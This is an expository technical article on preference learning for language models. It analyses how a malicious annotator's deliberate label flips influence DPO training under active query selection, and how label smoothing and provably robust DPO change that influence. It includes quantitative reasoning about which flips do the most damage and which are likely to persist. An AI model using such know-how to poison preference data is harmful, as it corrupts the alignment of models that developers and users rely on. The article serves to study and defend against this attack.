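# Noise-robust preference losses and the influence of single labels under active selection

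## Preference labels, wrong labels and active selection

Noise-robust preference losses are training objectives that limit the damage wrong labels do when an AI model learns from human preferences. Active selection uses the current state of the model to choose which questions human annotators answer, so that training needs fewer answers. Human labels are expensive and often wrong, so developers of large language models have reason to want both. But the two conflict, because a model that learns from fewer labels depends more on each one. Most research on robust losses has also assumed that labels go wrong by chance, whereas a malicious annotator chooses which labels to falsify.

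### Comparisons and the DPO loss

A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses to it and a label that records which response an annotator preferred. Learning from comparisons requires some account of how preferences produce labels. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each response y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), the reward, and lets the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two rewards:

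P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way to use such labels, first fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. In the form that Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, give it, the loss for one comparison is −log σ(m), where m is the margin. If a is the recorded winner and b the recorded loser,

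m = β · [ log( π(a | x) / π₀(a | x) ) − log( π(b | x) / π₀(b | x) ) ]

Here π(a | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response a, and π₀(a | x) is the probability under a fixed reference model, typically the same model before preference training. The positive constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. The margin is the winner's reward minus the loser's, as in the Bradley-Terry model, with β log(π/π₀) as the reward. If β is 0.1 and training has made the winner 100 times as likely as under the reference while leaving the loser's probability unchanged, the margin is 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46.

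At a margin of zero, the model rates the two responses equally, and at a negative margin it favours the response the annotator rejected. The loss is 0.69 at a tie, 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 3.05 at a margin of −3, so labels that contradict the model influence training most. A label flip swaps the recorded winner and loser. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) writes the label as a factor of +1 or −1 in front of the margin m, so a flip changes only the sign of m. If the model already ranks a pair correctly with a margin of 3, a flip raises the loss from 0.05 to 3.05, and training then pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

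Much of the theory uses a simplified, log-linear model, in which a parameter vector θ weights a list of numerical features ψ(x, y) that describe each response. The margin is then β(θ·v − c), where v = ψ(x, a) − ψ(x, b) is the feature difference between the two responses and c is a constant that comes from the reference model. Training on the label moves the parameters along v. If two responses differ only in length, their comparison affects only the weight for length.

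### How labels go wrong

Some labels look wrong only because the two responses are close in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, when the rewards differ by 0.4, about 40% of honest labels favour the response with the lower reward. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas et al., 2024) puts typical agreement among human labellers of preference data at 60% to 75%. Some of the disagreement surely comes from carelessness, but much of it may be honest. The ordinary DPO loss handles honest disagreement because it fits probabilities, which allow for minority answers at the predicted rate.

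Labels can also be wrong because of random errors, such as when an annotator misreads a response or clicks the wrong button. These errors swap the label with some fixed probability, whatever the comparison contains. Automated annotators make them too. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each label 50 pairs twice. The two labels matched more than 90% of the time for GPT-4 and only about 60% of the time for GPT-3.5. If independent random errors caused every mismatch, the error rates would be about 5% for GPT-4 and 28% for GPT-3.5. The true rates are probably lower, because some of the mismatches must come from close pairs.

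Unlike random errors, deliberate flips target the labels whose reversal best serves an attacker's goal, such as making a chatbot rank harmful answers above safe ones. Since anyone could ruin a model by reversing every label, theorists limit how many the attacker can flip. Yang and colleagues let the attacker inspect a finished dataset of N comparisons and flip any K or fewer. The defender knows an upper bound on K but not which labels were flipped, and has no clean data to check against. They argue that the attack is realistic partly because the attacker doesn't need to insert many new comparisons.

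Twenty-five flipped labels in a dataset of 500 are a 5% error rate whether they came from tired annotators or a hostile one. But random flips are spread across the dataset and partly cancel, because they push the parameters in different directions, while an attacker can choose flips that all push the same way.

### What a malicious annotator knows

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) models an adversary who, like an annotator, answers questions as they arrive, rather than one who edits a finished dataset. It uses the dueling bandit, a standard problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and observes only which of them won. In each round, the learner chooses a pair of responses, and the true label is drawn according to a preference probability like the Bradley-Terry one. The adversary sees the pair and the true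 label before deciding whether to flip the label, and may flip at most C labels over the whole run.

This is called a strong adversary; a weak one must commit to a decision before seeing the learner's choice. The strong version fits a malicious annotator well, since nobody can label a comparison without looking at it. It even overstates what she knows, because a real annotator has only her own opinion of the pair and must guess what an honest colleague would have answered. She cannot choose the prompt or write the responses, and she cannot exaggerate a preference because her answer is a single bit. She also cannot look ahead to later questions and save her budget for the best of them, as an attacker on a finished dataset effectively can.

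Under active selection, the learner picks questions for their value to training, so an annotator knows that her answer to any question she receives matters to the model, even if she knows nothing about the model's parameters. If questions were chosen at random, she would have to work out for herself which answers matter.

### How a learner chooses its queries

The simplest selection rules choose near ties, on the reasoning that a label the model can already predict teaches it little. Uncertainty sampling, an old rule from text classification, selects the pair whose estimated reward difference is closest to zero. For a single model, this is also the pair whose label has the highest predictive entropy, a measure of unpredictability that peaks when each response has a 50% chance of being preferred.

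Muldrew and colleagues also use the word entropy, but for the unpredictability of the text that the language model writes in response to a prompt. Selecting by this measure alone hardly improved on random selection. In an experiment on film reviews with 256 labels, it produced a model that beat its starting point in 74% of match-ups, against 76% for random selection. They recommend picking the pairs with the largest predicted reward gap, which is the opposite of uncertainty sampling. This rule reached 82% in the same test. Their explanation is that early in training a confident prediction is often wrong, and the DPO loss makes a large correction when a label contradicts it. A flipped label on a pair that the model had ranked correctly also produces a large correction, but in the wrong direction.

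Another family of methods trains several models on the same labels and requests new labels for pairs on which their predictions diverge. Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) scores a pair by the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If two models both predict 50%, the average is as uncertain as each prediction, so the score is zero. The models agree that the pair is a toss-up, and another label would resolve little. If one predicts 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but the score is 0.53 bits because each model is fairly sure and one of them must be mistaken. The score therefore distinguishes uncertainty that more labels can reduce from uncertainty that remains because the two options are closely matched.

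Melo and colleagues found that BALD alone did no better than random selection on a dataset of Reddit summaries. They attribute this to redundancy, because BALD scores pairs one at a time and so fills a batch with near-duplicates. Only about 70% of the prompts in a BALD batch were distinct. Their method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for prompts unlike those already in the training set. It matched random selection with 33% fewer labels on the Reddit data and 68% fewer on news summaries. Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, apply a related idea to choosing prompts. Their method selects the prompt with the widest gap between optimistic and pessimistic estimates of the best response's value. For language models, they estimate the uncertainty with dropout, switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much the output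 varies.

Rules from statistical experimental design query the least-known directions in feature space. In the log-linear model, each labelled comparison adds information along its feature difference v, and the learner sums this information in a matrix H. For each candidate comparison, it then computes √(vᵀH⁻¹v), which is proportional to the width of the confidence interval around the predicted reward difference. Active preference optimization (APO), a method of Das and colleagues, queries the candidate with the widest interval. If ninety comparisons have tested length and two have tested politeness, APO will query politeness next. D-optimal design picks the comparison that most increases the determinant of H, which shrinks the overall region of plausible parameters. Both rules favour high-leverage comparisons, whose labels can move the fitted model far because few other labels bear on the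 same direction.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the width of the interval around an estimated reward difference is a poor guide on its own when the aim is to predict which response wins. An interval settles the winner only if it excludes zero, whatever its width. Their greedy rule therefore subtracts the absolute size of the estimated reward difference from the width and queries the pair with the largest result. In their example, there are d independent directions, and all but one have a clear winner. The last has a reward difference of only ε. A rule based on width spreads its labels evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² of them, while the greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 directions and ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

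They also compared the rules on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, using a linear reward model on top of a frozen language model and batches of 50 queries. D-optimal design did well early but then stopped improving. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but ended near the greedy rule, which had the best accuracy overall. The greedy rule also did best on average when the resulting reward models were used to choose the best of eight responses, though some of the confidence intervals included zero. The theory behind the greedy rule assumes that every label is drawn from the preference probability. This assumption matters more in active learning than in passive learning, because uncertainty sampling and the greedy rule both use the current reward estimate to select queries. A flipped label distorts that estimate and can also change which queries are selected next.

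### Five hundred labels and one malicious annotator

Active selection reduces the number of labels needed, but the size of the reduction varies widely. BAL-PM's results show factors of about 1.5 and 3. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, put the factor at two to five in earlier work and report more than ten for their own system at Google DeepMind. For each prompt, the system samples sixteen responses and requests a label for the pair on which a hundred small reward networks disagree most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched conventional RLHF with 200,000. Tenfold is best read as the optimistic end of the range, because a reward model supplied those labels in place of human raters, and because some of the gain comes from updating the language model continually as labels arrive.

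Suppose an active learner needs 500 labels to reach the quality a passive learner reaches with 5,000. Ten annotators share the work equally, and one of them is malicious. If she flips 25 labels, she corrupts 0.5% of the passive dataset and 5% of the active one. If she flips every label she gives, she corrupts 10% of either dataset. The effect may still differ, because the passive learner's comparisons are a random sample and thousands of honest labels cover similar material to hers. The active learner deliberately selects comparisons about which it has little information, so there may be few honest labels to outweigh a false one.

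Her employer could train with label smoothing or provably robust DPO, which correct for an assumed rate of error, or with a loss that gives less weight to labels to which the model assigns low probability. These losses were designed for noisy labels. Do they also limit an annotator's influence if she flips labels on purpose and the learner chooses which comparisons she labels?

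## What one label can change: loss slope, leverage and the number of labels

The influence of a label is the change in the fitted model from flipping that label alone. In the log-linear model, influence is the product of slope and leverage. The slope depends on the loss function and determines how hard a flip pushes the parameters. The leverage depends on how many other labels give information about the same direction in feature space, and it determines how far the parameters move in response. Noise-robust losses are designed to change the slope, while active selection mostly changes the leverage.

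### The push from a flipped label

Training lowers the loss by moving the parameters against its gradient. For a single comparison under the DPO loss, the gradient is

−β · σ(−m) · v

The label therefore pushes the parameters along the feature difference v with a strength proportional to the loss slope σ(−m), which is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin m. The slope is 0.5 at a tie, about 0.05 at a margin of 3 and about 0.95 at a margin of −3.

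A flip reverses the signs of both v and m, so the gradient becomes β · σ(m) · v. Subtracting the old gradient from the new one gives

β · σ(m) · v + β · σ(−m) · v = β · v

because σ(m) and σ(−m) always add up to 1. A flip thus shifts the gradient by the same vector at every margin. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* introduced this result, and Yang and colleagues build their defences on it. If the model favours the recorded winner by a margin of 3, the honest label pushes with a strength of 0.05 and the false one pushes the opposite way with 0.95. At a tie, each would push with 0.5. The total is 1 in both cases. A false label does push harder when it contradicts a confident model, but the honest label it replaces would have pushed hardly at all.

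For any other loss with slope s(m), the same subtraction gives a shift of β · [s(m) + s(−m)] · v. The sum in brackets, called the slope factor, is always 1 for DPO, but a different loss can make it smaller at all margins or only at some.

### From the push to the fitted model

Training ends where the pushes from all the labels cancel. A flip upsets this balance, and the parameters move until the pushes from the other labels have changed enough to restore it. The distance depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast its gradient changes as the parameters move. Under DPO, each comparison adds β² · σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) · vvᵀ to the Hessian H, the matrix that records the curvature in every direction. The number σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) is 0.25 at a tie and only 0.045 at a margin of 3 or −3. To a first approximation, a flip changes the parameters by

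−[s(m) + s(−m)] · β · H⁻¹v

Leverage enters through the vector H⁻¹v, which is long when few other labels provide information about the direction v. Flipping a label leaves H unchanged at any given parameter values, because the curvature is the same at m and −m. Leverage therefore depends on the question, not the answer. H must be the Hessian of the loss being used. A loss that halves every slope also halves the curvature, so it produces the same fitted model.

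Suppose some pairs of responses differ only in length and the others only in politeness. The two directions are perpendicular, every v has length 1, β is 1 and all margins are close to zero. A passive learner collects 95 labels on length and 5 on politeness. The curvature is then 95 × 0.25 = 23.75 along length and 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 along politeness. Flipping one length label moves the length parameter by 1/23.75, or 0.042, while flipping one politeness label moves the politeness parameter by 1/1.25, or 0.8.

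An exact calculation gives nearly the same figures. If the politeness labels split three to two, the best fit gives the polite response a 60% chance of winning. Flipping one label in the majority lowers that chance to 40% and moves the parameter by 0.81. If the length labels split 48 to 47, flipping one label in the majority lowers the chance from 50.5% to 49.5%.

The influence function is a general statistical tool for such calculations. In *Conditionally Unbiased Bounded Influence Estimation in General Regression Models*, Künsch, Stefanski and Carroll (1989) write it as an inverse matrix multiplied by the gradient of one data point, and interpret it as the approximate effect of adding or deleting that point. A flip deletes an honest label and adds a false one, so its effect is the difference between two such terms.

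*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) applies the influence function to DPO and its variants, defining it as the rate at which the fitted parameters change when the share of flipped labels rises from zero. To compare losses, the paper uses the average gradient of the flipped comparisons without the inverse Hessian. On this measure, a flipped label's influence under DPO approaches a constant above zero as the model disagrees more strongly with the label. This result describes the slope factor and is the same whether 5 or 95 labels determine a parameter, although in the example that makes a nineteenfold difference to the effect a flip can have.

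*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* also gives a bound that needs no approximation. If the curvature is at least μ in every direction, a flip moves the parameters by at most β‖v‖/μ, where ‖v‖ is the length of v. The guarantees of Yang and colleagues have the same form, a gradient error divided by the smallest curvature. Such bounds can be loose because μ is the curvature in the least-known direction. In the example, setting μ to 1.25 gives a limit of 0.8 for every label, including the 95 labels on length, whose actual influence is 0.042.

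For neural networks, flipping a label shifts the gradient by β times the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, and this shift changes during training. The loss is also generally nonconvex, so the curvature need not be positive in every direction. Yang and colleagues give both reasons for not extending their guarantees beyond the log-linear model. The shift is still constant for reward models that are linear in fixed features, such as Zhao and Jun's.

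### Bounded-influence regression

Regression has the same two factors. In ordinary least squares, the residual, the gap between the observed value and the predicted one, corresponds to the loss slope. Welsch (1980), in *Regression Sensitivity Analysis and Bounded-Influence Estimation*, examined both factors in a model of house prices across 506 census tracts in and around Boston. The average leverage in such a model is the number of coefficients divided by the number of observations, here 14/506, or about 0.03. One tract in Charlestown had a leverage of 0.295. Its residual was not among the largest, yet deleting the tract changed its own predicted price by 1.66 standard errors, the largest such change for any tract. The tract with the largest residual had less than half that influence.

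Huber's 1973 robust estimator limits only the slope of the loss. It squares small residuals, but beyond a cutoff the loss rises in a straight line, so the slope stops increasing with the residual. When Welsch applied it, the influence of the Charlestown tract fell only from 1.66 to 1.20. He then reduced the weight of each tract whose measured influence, essentially leverage times residual, passed a limit, and the Charlestown tract's influence dropped to 0.13. The estimated effect of crime on prices, which depended heavily on a few such tracts, changed from −0.0119 to −0.0141. Huber's estimator had moved it slightly the other way, to −0.011.

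Preference learning starts close to Huber's position, since the DPO slope never exceeds 1. *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (2016) makes the equivalent point about logistic regression, which uses the same loss. A wrong label has limited influence because it can take only two values, but extreme features can have unlimited influence under ordinary maximum likelihood. Künsch and colleagues trace this to the gradient, which is proportional to the feature vector. Extreme features are probably less of a concern for language models. Yang and colleagues assume that each response's feature vector has length at most 1, so v has length at most 2. High leverage then comes mainly from a shortage of other labels in the same direction.

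Several estimators limit both slope and leverage. Mallows proposed weighting each data point by a function of its features alone. In the version in *Robust Linear Regression* (2014), the weight is √(1 − h), where h is the leverage. High-leverage points therefore lose weight even when they agree with the rest of the data, and these points are often the most informative. Uncertainty weighting applies Mallows's idea to preference labels. Schweppe's form, which *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (2015) compares with Mallows's, reduces a data point's effect only when its residual is too large for its leverage, so a high-leverage point that fits the model well keeps its full effect.

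Schweppe's form can bias the fit to preference labels because its weight depends on the answer. Suppose 80% of honest annotators prefer response a, and the model predicts exactly that. Each label for a pushes the predicted probability up with a strength of 0.2, and each label against it pushes the probability down with a strength of 0.8. The pushes balance because there are four times as many labels for a. If a robust method caps every push at 0.4, the minority's total push halves while the majority's is unchanged, so the fitted probability drifts above 80%. Künsch and colleagues restore the balance by adding a correction to each residual, which they can compute directly for logistic regression. Mallows weights don't need this correction because they don't depend on the answer.

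Even the best of these estimators cannot reduce the largest influence below a certain minimum. Krasker and Welsch, in 1982, measured influence in standard errors of the estimate, which makes it comparable between well-known and poorly known parameters. Künsch and colleagues adopt this scale and point out that the largest squared influence must be at least the number of parameters p, because the squared influence of all data points averages exactly p. In a dataset of n labels, adding some label must therefore shift some combination of parameters by at least √(p/n) standard errors. With two parameters, the minimum is 0.14 for 100 labels and 0.45 for 10. Reweighting can even out the influence of the labels, but lowering the minimum takes more labels.

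Giving all five politeness labels half weight halves the push from a flipped label, but it also halves the curvature that resists the push, so the parameter still moves by 0.8. The weights help when some of the curvature comes from another source, such as a penalty on moving away from the reference model. A quadratic penalty that adds 1 to the curvature in every direction reduces the effect of a politeness flip from 0.8 to 0.44 with full weights and to 0.31 with half weights. The penalty and the half weights also reduce the influence of honest labels. The penalty alone shrinks the estimated preference for politeness to 56% of its unpenalized value, and adding the half weights shrinks it to 38%.

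*Robust Linear Regression* reports that Mallows and Schweppe estimators can fail completely once a fraction 1/(p + 1) of the data is corrupted, where p is the number of features. With the 384 features that Yang and colleagues use in their main experiments, that would be one data point in 385. However, this limit applies to linear regression, where a false value can be arbitrary, while a preference label can only be flipped.

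### Active selection with a fixed number of labels

If the number of labels stays the same, a learner that seeks out high-leverage comparisons ends up, perhaps unexpectedly, with low-leverage labels.

The selection scores from experimental design measure leverage. Under DPO, a flip moves a pair's own margin by β²vᵀH⁻¹v, which is APO's score, √(vᵀH⁻¹v), squared and multiplied by a constant. A new label also adds some curvature, which reduces the movement but does not change the ranking of the candidates. If all the candidates are close to a tie, greedy D-optimal design ranks them in the same order, because the determinant of H grows most when vᵀH⁻¹v is largest. At each step, these rules therefore choose the pair whose margin would move most if its label were false.

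But each answer also reduces the leverage of every label in that direction. Over many queries, the rule evens out leverage across directions. If we ignore differences in curvature, the leverage of a pair is h = vᵀM⁻¹v, where M is the sum of vvᵀ over the labelled comparisons. The average of h over those comparisons is always d/n, where d is the number of independent directions and n is the number of labels, so no design can bring the largest leverage below d/n. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that a D-optimal design reaches this minimum and is also G-optimal, meaning that it minimizes the largest prediction variance among the candidates.

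This holds because giving a pair more labels raises the logarithm of the determinant of M at a rate equal to that pair's leverage. If any candidate had above-average leverage, moving labels to it would increase the determinant, so no candidate can have above-average leverage when the determinant is at its maximum. The theorem allows fractional numbers of labels, and rounding them to whole numbers makes the result slightly worse.

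In the example, the optimal design for 100 labels puts 50 on length and 50 on politeness. A flip then moves either parameter by 0.08, which is about twice the previous figure for length but a tenth of that for politeness. With the same number of labels, well-designed active selection limits the damage from the worst single flip.

### Active selection with fewer labels

In practice, an active learner would usually stop earlier, for example after ten labels, with five in each direction. It would then estimate both parameters as precisely as the passive learner estimates the politeness parameter from 100 labels.

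| Labels (length / politeness) | Effect of a length flip | Effect of a politeness flip | Average over all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 passive (95 / 5) | 0.042 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 100 active (50 / 50) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 10 active (5 / 5) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The largest influence of a single label is 0.8 in both the passive dataset of 100 labels and the active dataset of 10. Only 5 of the passive labels have that much influence, but all 10 active labels do. An attacker who can inspect the finished data and flip one label does equally well against either dataset, because she can pick a politeness label in the passive one. For an annotator who must answer whatever question she receives, the chance of getting a question whose label has that much influence is 5% with the passive learner and 100% with the active one.

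As long as the margins stay close to zero, the average influence of a label depends only on the number of labels. For the employer choosing between 5,000 passive labels and 500 active ones, a label in the active dataset therefore has about ten times as much influence on average, whatever the selection rule. An annotator who flips 25 labels has about ten times as much influence in the active dataset too. If she instead flips every label she gives, and her questions are a random tenth of the total, she gains nothing on average, because she gives a tenth as many labels, each with about ten times the influence. Buying fewer labels is therefore much more dangerous when the number of flips is fixed than when the attacker controls a fixed share of the labels.

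The number of flips needed for a targeted attack similarly depends on the number of labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* gives a minimum number of flips for moving the fitted model to a target the attacker chooses: the norm of the clean loss's gradient at the target, divided by the largest shift in that gradient that one flip can cause. The gradient is a sum over all the honest labels, so its norm typically grows with the dataset. Moving the length parameter by 0.8 takes about 19 flips against the passive learner's 95 labels on length, but only one against the active learner's five.

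### Near ties

Selection rules that favor near ties change a label's influence through the margin. Under DPO, the margin affects the curvature but not the slope factor. If n labels bear on one direction in parameter space, flipping one of them moves the parameter by about 4/n when the margins are near zero and by about 22/n when they are near 3. Labels on near ties therefore constrain the parameters more than the same number of labels on clear winners.

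However, a small change in the prediction matters more near a tie. With 95 labels on length, flipping one label changes the predicted chance of winning by about one percentage point, whether the labels split 48 to 47 or 90 to 5. The flip reverses the predicted winner in the first case and lowers a 95% chance to 94% in the second. Selecting near ties therefore concentrates the labels on questions where a small error is enough to change the answer. If the loss has a slope factor that varies with the margin, the factor's values near zero margin are then the ones that matter, and reducing it at large margins helps little.

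### Early labels and later queries

Influence is highest at the start, when H is small. If a learner has two politeness labels and they disagree, its estimate is a tie. Flipping one makes them unanimous, and without a penalty the fitted parameter goes to infinity. After 50 labels, a flip moves the parameter by only 0.08. The confidence interval that Zhao and Jun use does not apply to these first rounds, because its proof requires that no labelled comparison has a leverage above a certain threshold. In the two-direction example, at 95% confidence, this takes about 2,000 labels in each direction. The constants in such proofs are very cautious, so this figure is a poor estimate of how many labels a developer would need.

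Honest labels gradually dilute an early flip if the learner keeps asking about the same direction, which depends on the selection rule. In a linear model, rules based only on the width of the interval don't depend on the answers, so a false answer cannot redirect them. In the logistic model, the answers affect the width slightly, through the curvature. Uncertainty sampling is far more exposed because it selects pairs by their estimated reward difference. If five politeness labels split three to two, the estimated difference is 0.41. Flipping one of the two minority labels makes the split four to one and raises the estimate to 1.39, so the learner is likely to turn to other pairs and may never correct the error. A flip that creates a false tie instead attracts more questions and, with them, honest answers. False labels are therefore more likely to last if they exaggerate preferences the model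 already has, and a dishonest annotator could exploit this.

Zhao and Jun's more theoretical algorithm, which works in rounds, has a partial safeguard against this. In each round it drops the pairs whose estimated reward difference exceeds a threshold, so a false answer could remove a pair too early. Once no pairs remain, the algorithm asks all the questions from the main rounds again and fits the final model only to the new answers. It does this because its confidence interval is valid only if the choice of questions did not depend on the answers used in the fit. As a result, a false answer in the earlier rounds can affect which questions the learner asks but cannot directly distort the final model. The second set of labels offsets part of the reduction in labelling that active selection was meant to provide. A malicious annotator who answers in the final round still has the full influence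 of any label in that dataset. Zhao and Jun's simpler greedy algorithm does not collect new answers, and fits the final model to the same ones that guided its queries.

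## Losses that correct for an assumed error rate: label smoothing and provably robust DPO

If annotators mislabel a fixed share of comparisons at random, a developer can estimate that share and build it into the loss. Label smoothing and provably robust DPO both do this with one parameter e, the assumed probability that a label is wrong. Label smoothing reduces a flipped label's influence relative to ordinary DPO, while robust DPO increases it. Each method changes the influence of honest labels by the same factor as that of flipped ones.

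### Two ways to use an assumed error rate

Write ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) for the DPO loss at margin m. If the recorded label is wrong, the loss for the correct label is the mirror image, ℓ(−m). Label smoothing is an older technique from classification, which Eric Mitchell adapted to DPO in a 2023 note under the name conservative DPO. It averages the two losses according to how likely each label is to be right:

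(1 − e) · ℓ(m) + e · ℓ(−m)

On average over random flips, this does not equal the DPO loss on clean labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, remove the bias by subtracting the mirror image instead of adding it, and then dividing by 1 − 2e:

[ (1 − e) · ℓ(m) − e · ℓ(−m) ] / (1 − 2e)

The assumed rate must be below one half, since labels that are wrong half the time carry no information.

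The proof that this loss is unbiased takes a few lines. Suppose the honest label has margin m. With probability 1 − e the dataset contains that label, and with probability e it contains the opposite one, which swaps m and −m in the formula. The average loss is

{ (1 − e) · [(1 − e) · ℓ(m) − e · ℓ(−m)] + e · [(1 − e) · ℓ(−m) − e · ℓ(m)] } / (1 − 2e)

The two terms in ℓ(−m) cancel, leaving [(1 − e)² − e²] · ℓ(m) / (1 − 2e). Because (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e, this equals ℓ(m). The result holds for all parameter values, so with enough labels, minimizing the corrected loss on noisy data leads to the same model as minimizing the DPO loss on clean data.

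For a finite number of labels, Chowdhury and colleagues bound the gap between the expected reward of the best possible model and that of the trained one. In the log-linear model, if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space, the gap is at most of the order

√κ / [γ · β · (1 − 2e)] · √(d/n)

Here d is the number of parameters and n the number of labels. The number κ is large when the responses in the dataset cover the features poorly, and γ is a lower bound on σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so it is small when some margins can be large. Without label noise, the same bound holds for ordinary DPO with e set to zero. Random flips therefore multiply the error bound by 1/(1 − 2e), and guaranteeing a given accuracy takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. That is about 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10% and 6.25 times as many at 30%, so by this measure 500 labels at the 30% rate are worth 80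 clean ones. The proof assumes that prompts come from a fixed distribution and responses from the model as it was before preference training. An active learner violates this assumption when it picks comparisons based on earlier answers.

### Both corrections rescale the labels

The DPO loss and its mirror image differ by a straight line, because ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m. Substituting this into the two formulas gives

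label smoothing: ℓ(m) + e · m

robust DPO: ℓ(m) − e/(1 − 2e) · m

The loss slopes are therefore σ(−m) − e for label smoothing and σ(−m) + e/(1 − 2e) for robust DPO, as Chowdhury and colleagues also find. Each loss differs from the DPO loss only by a term linear in the margin, so all three have the same curvature at any given margin.

The effect is easier to see if the label is a number. Fix the order of the two responses, let z be the model's margin in favour of the first, and code the label as y = 1 if the annotator preferred the first response and y = −1 if she preferred the second. The recorded winner's margin is then m = y · z, and the DPO loss is

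log( 2 cosh(z/2) ) − y · z/2

The term with the hyperbolic cosine is the same for either label, so the label affects the loss only through y · z/2. Label smoothing multiplies y by 1 − 2e, and robust DPO divides it by 1 − 2e. With e = 0.3, each label counts 0.4 times as much as under DPO with label smoothing, and 2.5 times as much with robust DPO. The slope factors are also 0.4 and 2.5 at every margin, so both losses treat near ties, which many selection rules favour, like any other comparison.

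| With e = 0.3 | DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at a margin of −3 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.70 |
| Slope at a tie | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| Slope at a margin of 3 | 0.05 | −0.25 | 0.80 |
| Slope factor | 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Fit to five labels that split 3–2 | 60% | 54% | 75% |
| Fit after flipping one majority label | 40% | 46% | 25% |

The last two rows return to the five politeness labels of the earlier example. A flip moves the politeness parameter by 0.81 under DPO, 0.32 under label smoothing and 2.20 under robust DPO. The shift under robust DPO is more than 2.5 times the shift under DPO because robust DPO also pushes the fitted margins further from zero, where the curvature is lower and the leverage higher. This side effect matters more for clear preferences. If 100 labels on one question split 80 to 20 and the developer assumes an error rate of 10%, the slope factors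 are 0.8 for label smoothing and 1.25 for robust DPO. But compared with DPO, flipping one majority label moves the fitted parameter 0.67 times as far under label smoothing and 1.8 times as far under robust DPO.

In the table, a single flip reverses the predicted winner under all three losses. In the log-linear model, the labels affect the fit only through the sum of y · v over all comparisons. Each correction multiplies the whole sum by a constant, so neither can change the share that comes from a malicious annotator. Label smoothing reduces her influence over the size of the fitted parameters, but it reduces everyone else's by the same proportion.

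At realistic error rates, the reduction is small anyway. Suppose the employer with 500 actively chosen labels expects 25 of them to be flipped and sets e to 0.05. Label smoothing then cuts the slope factor by 10%, but moving from 5,000 passive labels to 500 active ones raised the average influence of a label about tenfold. Offsetting that increase through the slope alone would require an e of 0.45, which would also shrink the signal from correct labels to a tenth of its size.

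Label smoothing does limit the effect of a flipped label in one case where DPO does not. When two politeness labels disagree, flipping one so that they agree sends the parameter to infinity under DPO. With e = 0.3, label smoothing never fits a probability above 70%, so the parameter moves by only 0.85. The same limit applies to unanimous honest labels, however many there are.

### Why an unbiased loss raises the influence of each label

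Suppose random errors flip three of ten labels on a pair where every honest annotator prefers the same response, and the model starts at a tie. Under robust DPO with e = 0.3, the seven correct labels each push the model toward the preferred response with a strength of 1.25, and the three wrong ones each push it away with the same strength, for a net push of 5. Ten clean labels under ordinary DPO would give the same net push, with a strength of 0.5 each, so robust DPO restores the push that the errors cancelled, without identifying the wrong labels.

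If a malicious annotator flips a fourth label, the net push falls from 5 to 2.5 under robust DPO, from 2 to 1 under ordinary DPO and from 0.8 to 0.4 under label smoothing. The push halves in every case, but the absolute change is largest under robust DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their loss pushes harder in the wrong direction than DPO on a flipped comparison, but they argue that flips are the minority, so the model still moves faster in the right direction on average. That argument depends on flips being random. An annotator who chooses which labels to flip can make all the flips push in the same direction, and there may be no correct labels along that direction to outnumber them.

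Any method that recovers the true preferences from noisy votes must have this amplification. If a fraction p of honest annotators would choose a response, random flips at error rate e bring its expected share of the recorded votes to e + (1 − 2e)p. With an error rate of 30%, true preferences between 0% and 100% produce expected vote shares between 30% and 70%. Recovering p means stretching this range back to the full one, so a change of one percentage point in the votes becomes 2.5 points in the estimate. Label smoothing avoids the amplification because it doesn't recover p, and instead shrinks the range further, to between 42% and 58%.

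Chowdhury and colleagues also show that their loss has bounded variance, but they calculate the variance before dividing the loss by 1 − 2e. This division multiplies the whole loss by a constant, so it changes neither the fitted model nor the influence of a flip. Without it, the slope factor at e = 0.3 is 1, the same as for DPO, but the curvature is 0.4 times DPO's, so a flip still moves the fitted model about 2.5 times as far as under DPO, to a first approximation.

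### Pushing on pairs the model already fits

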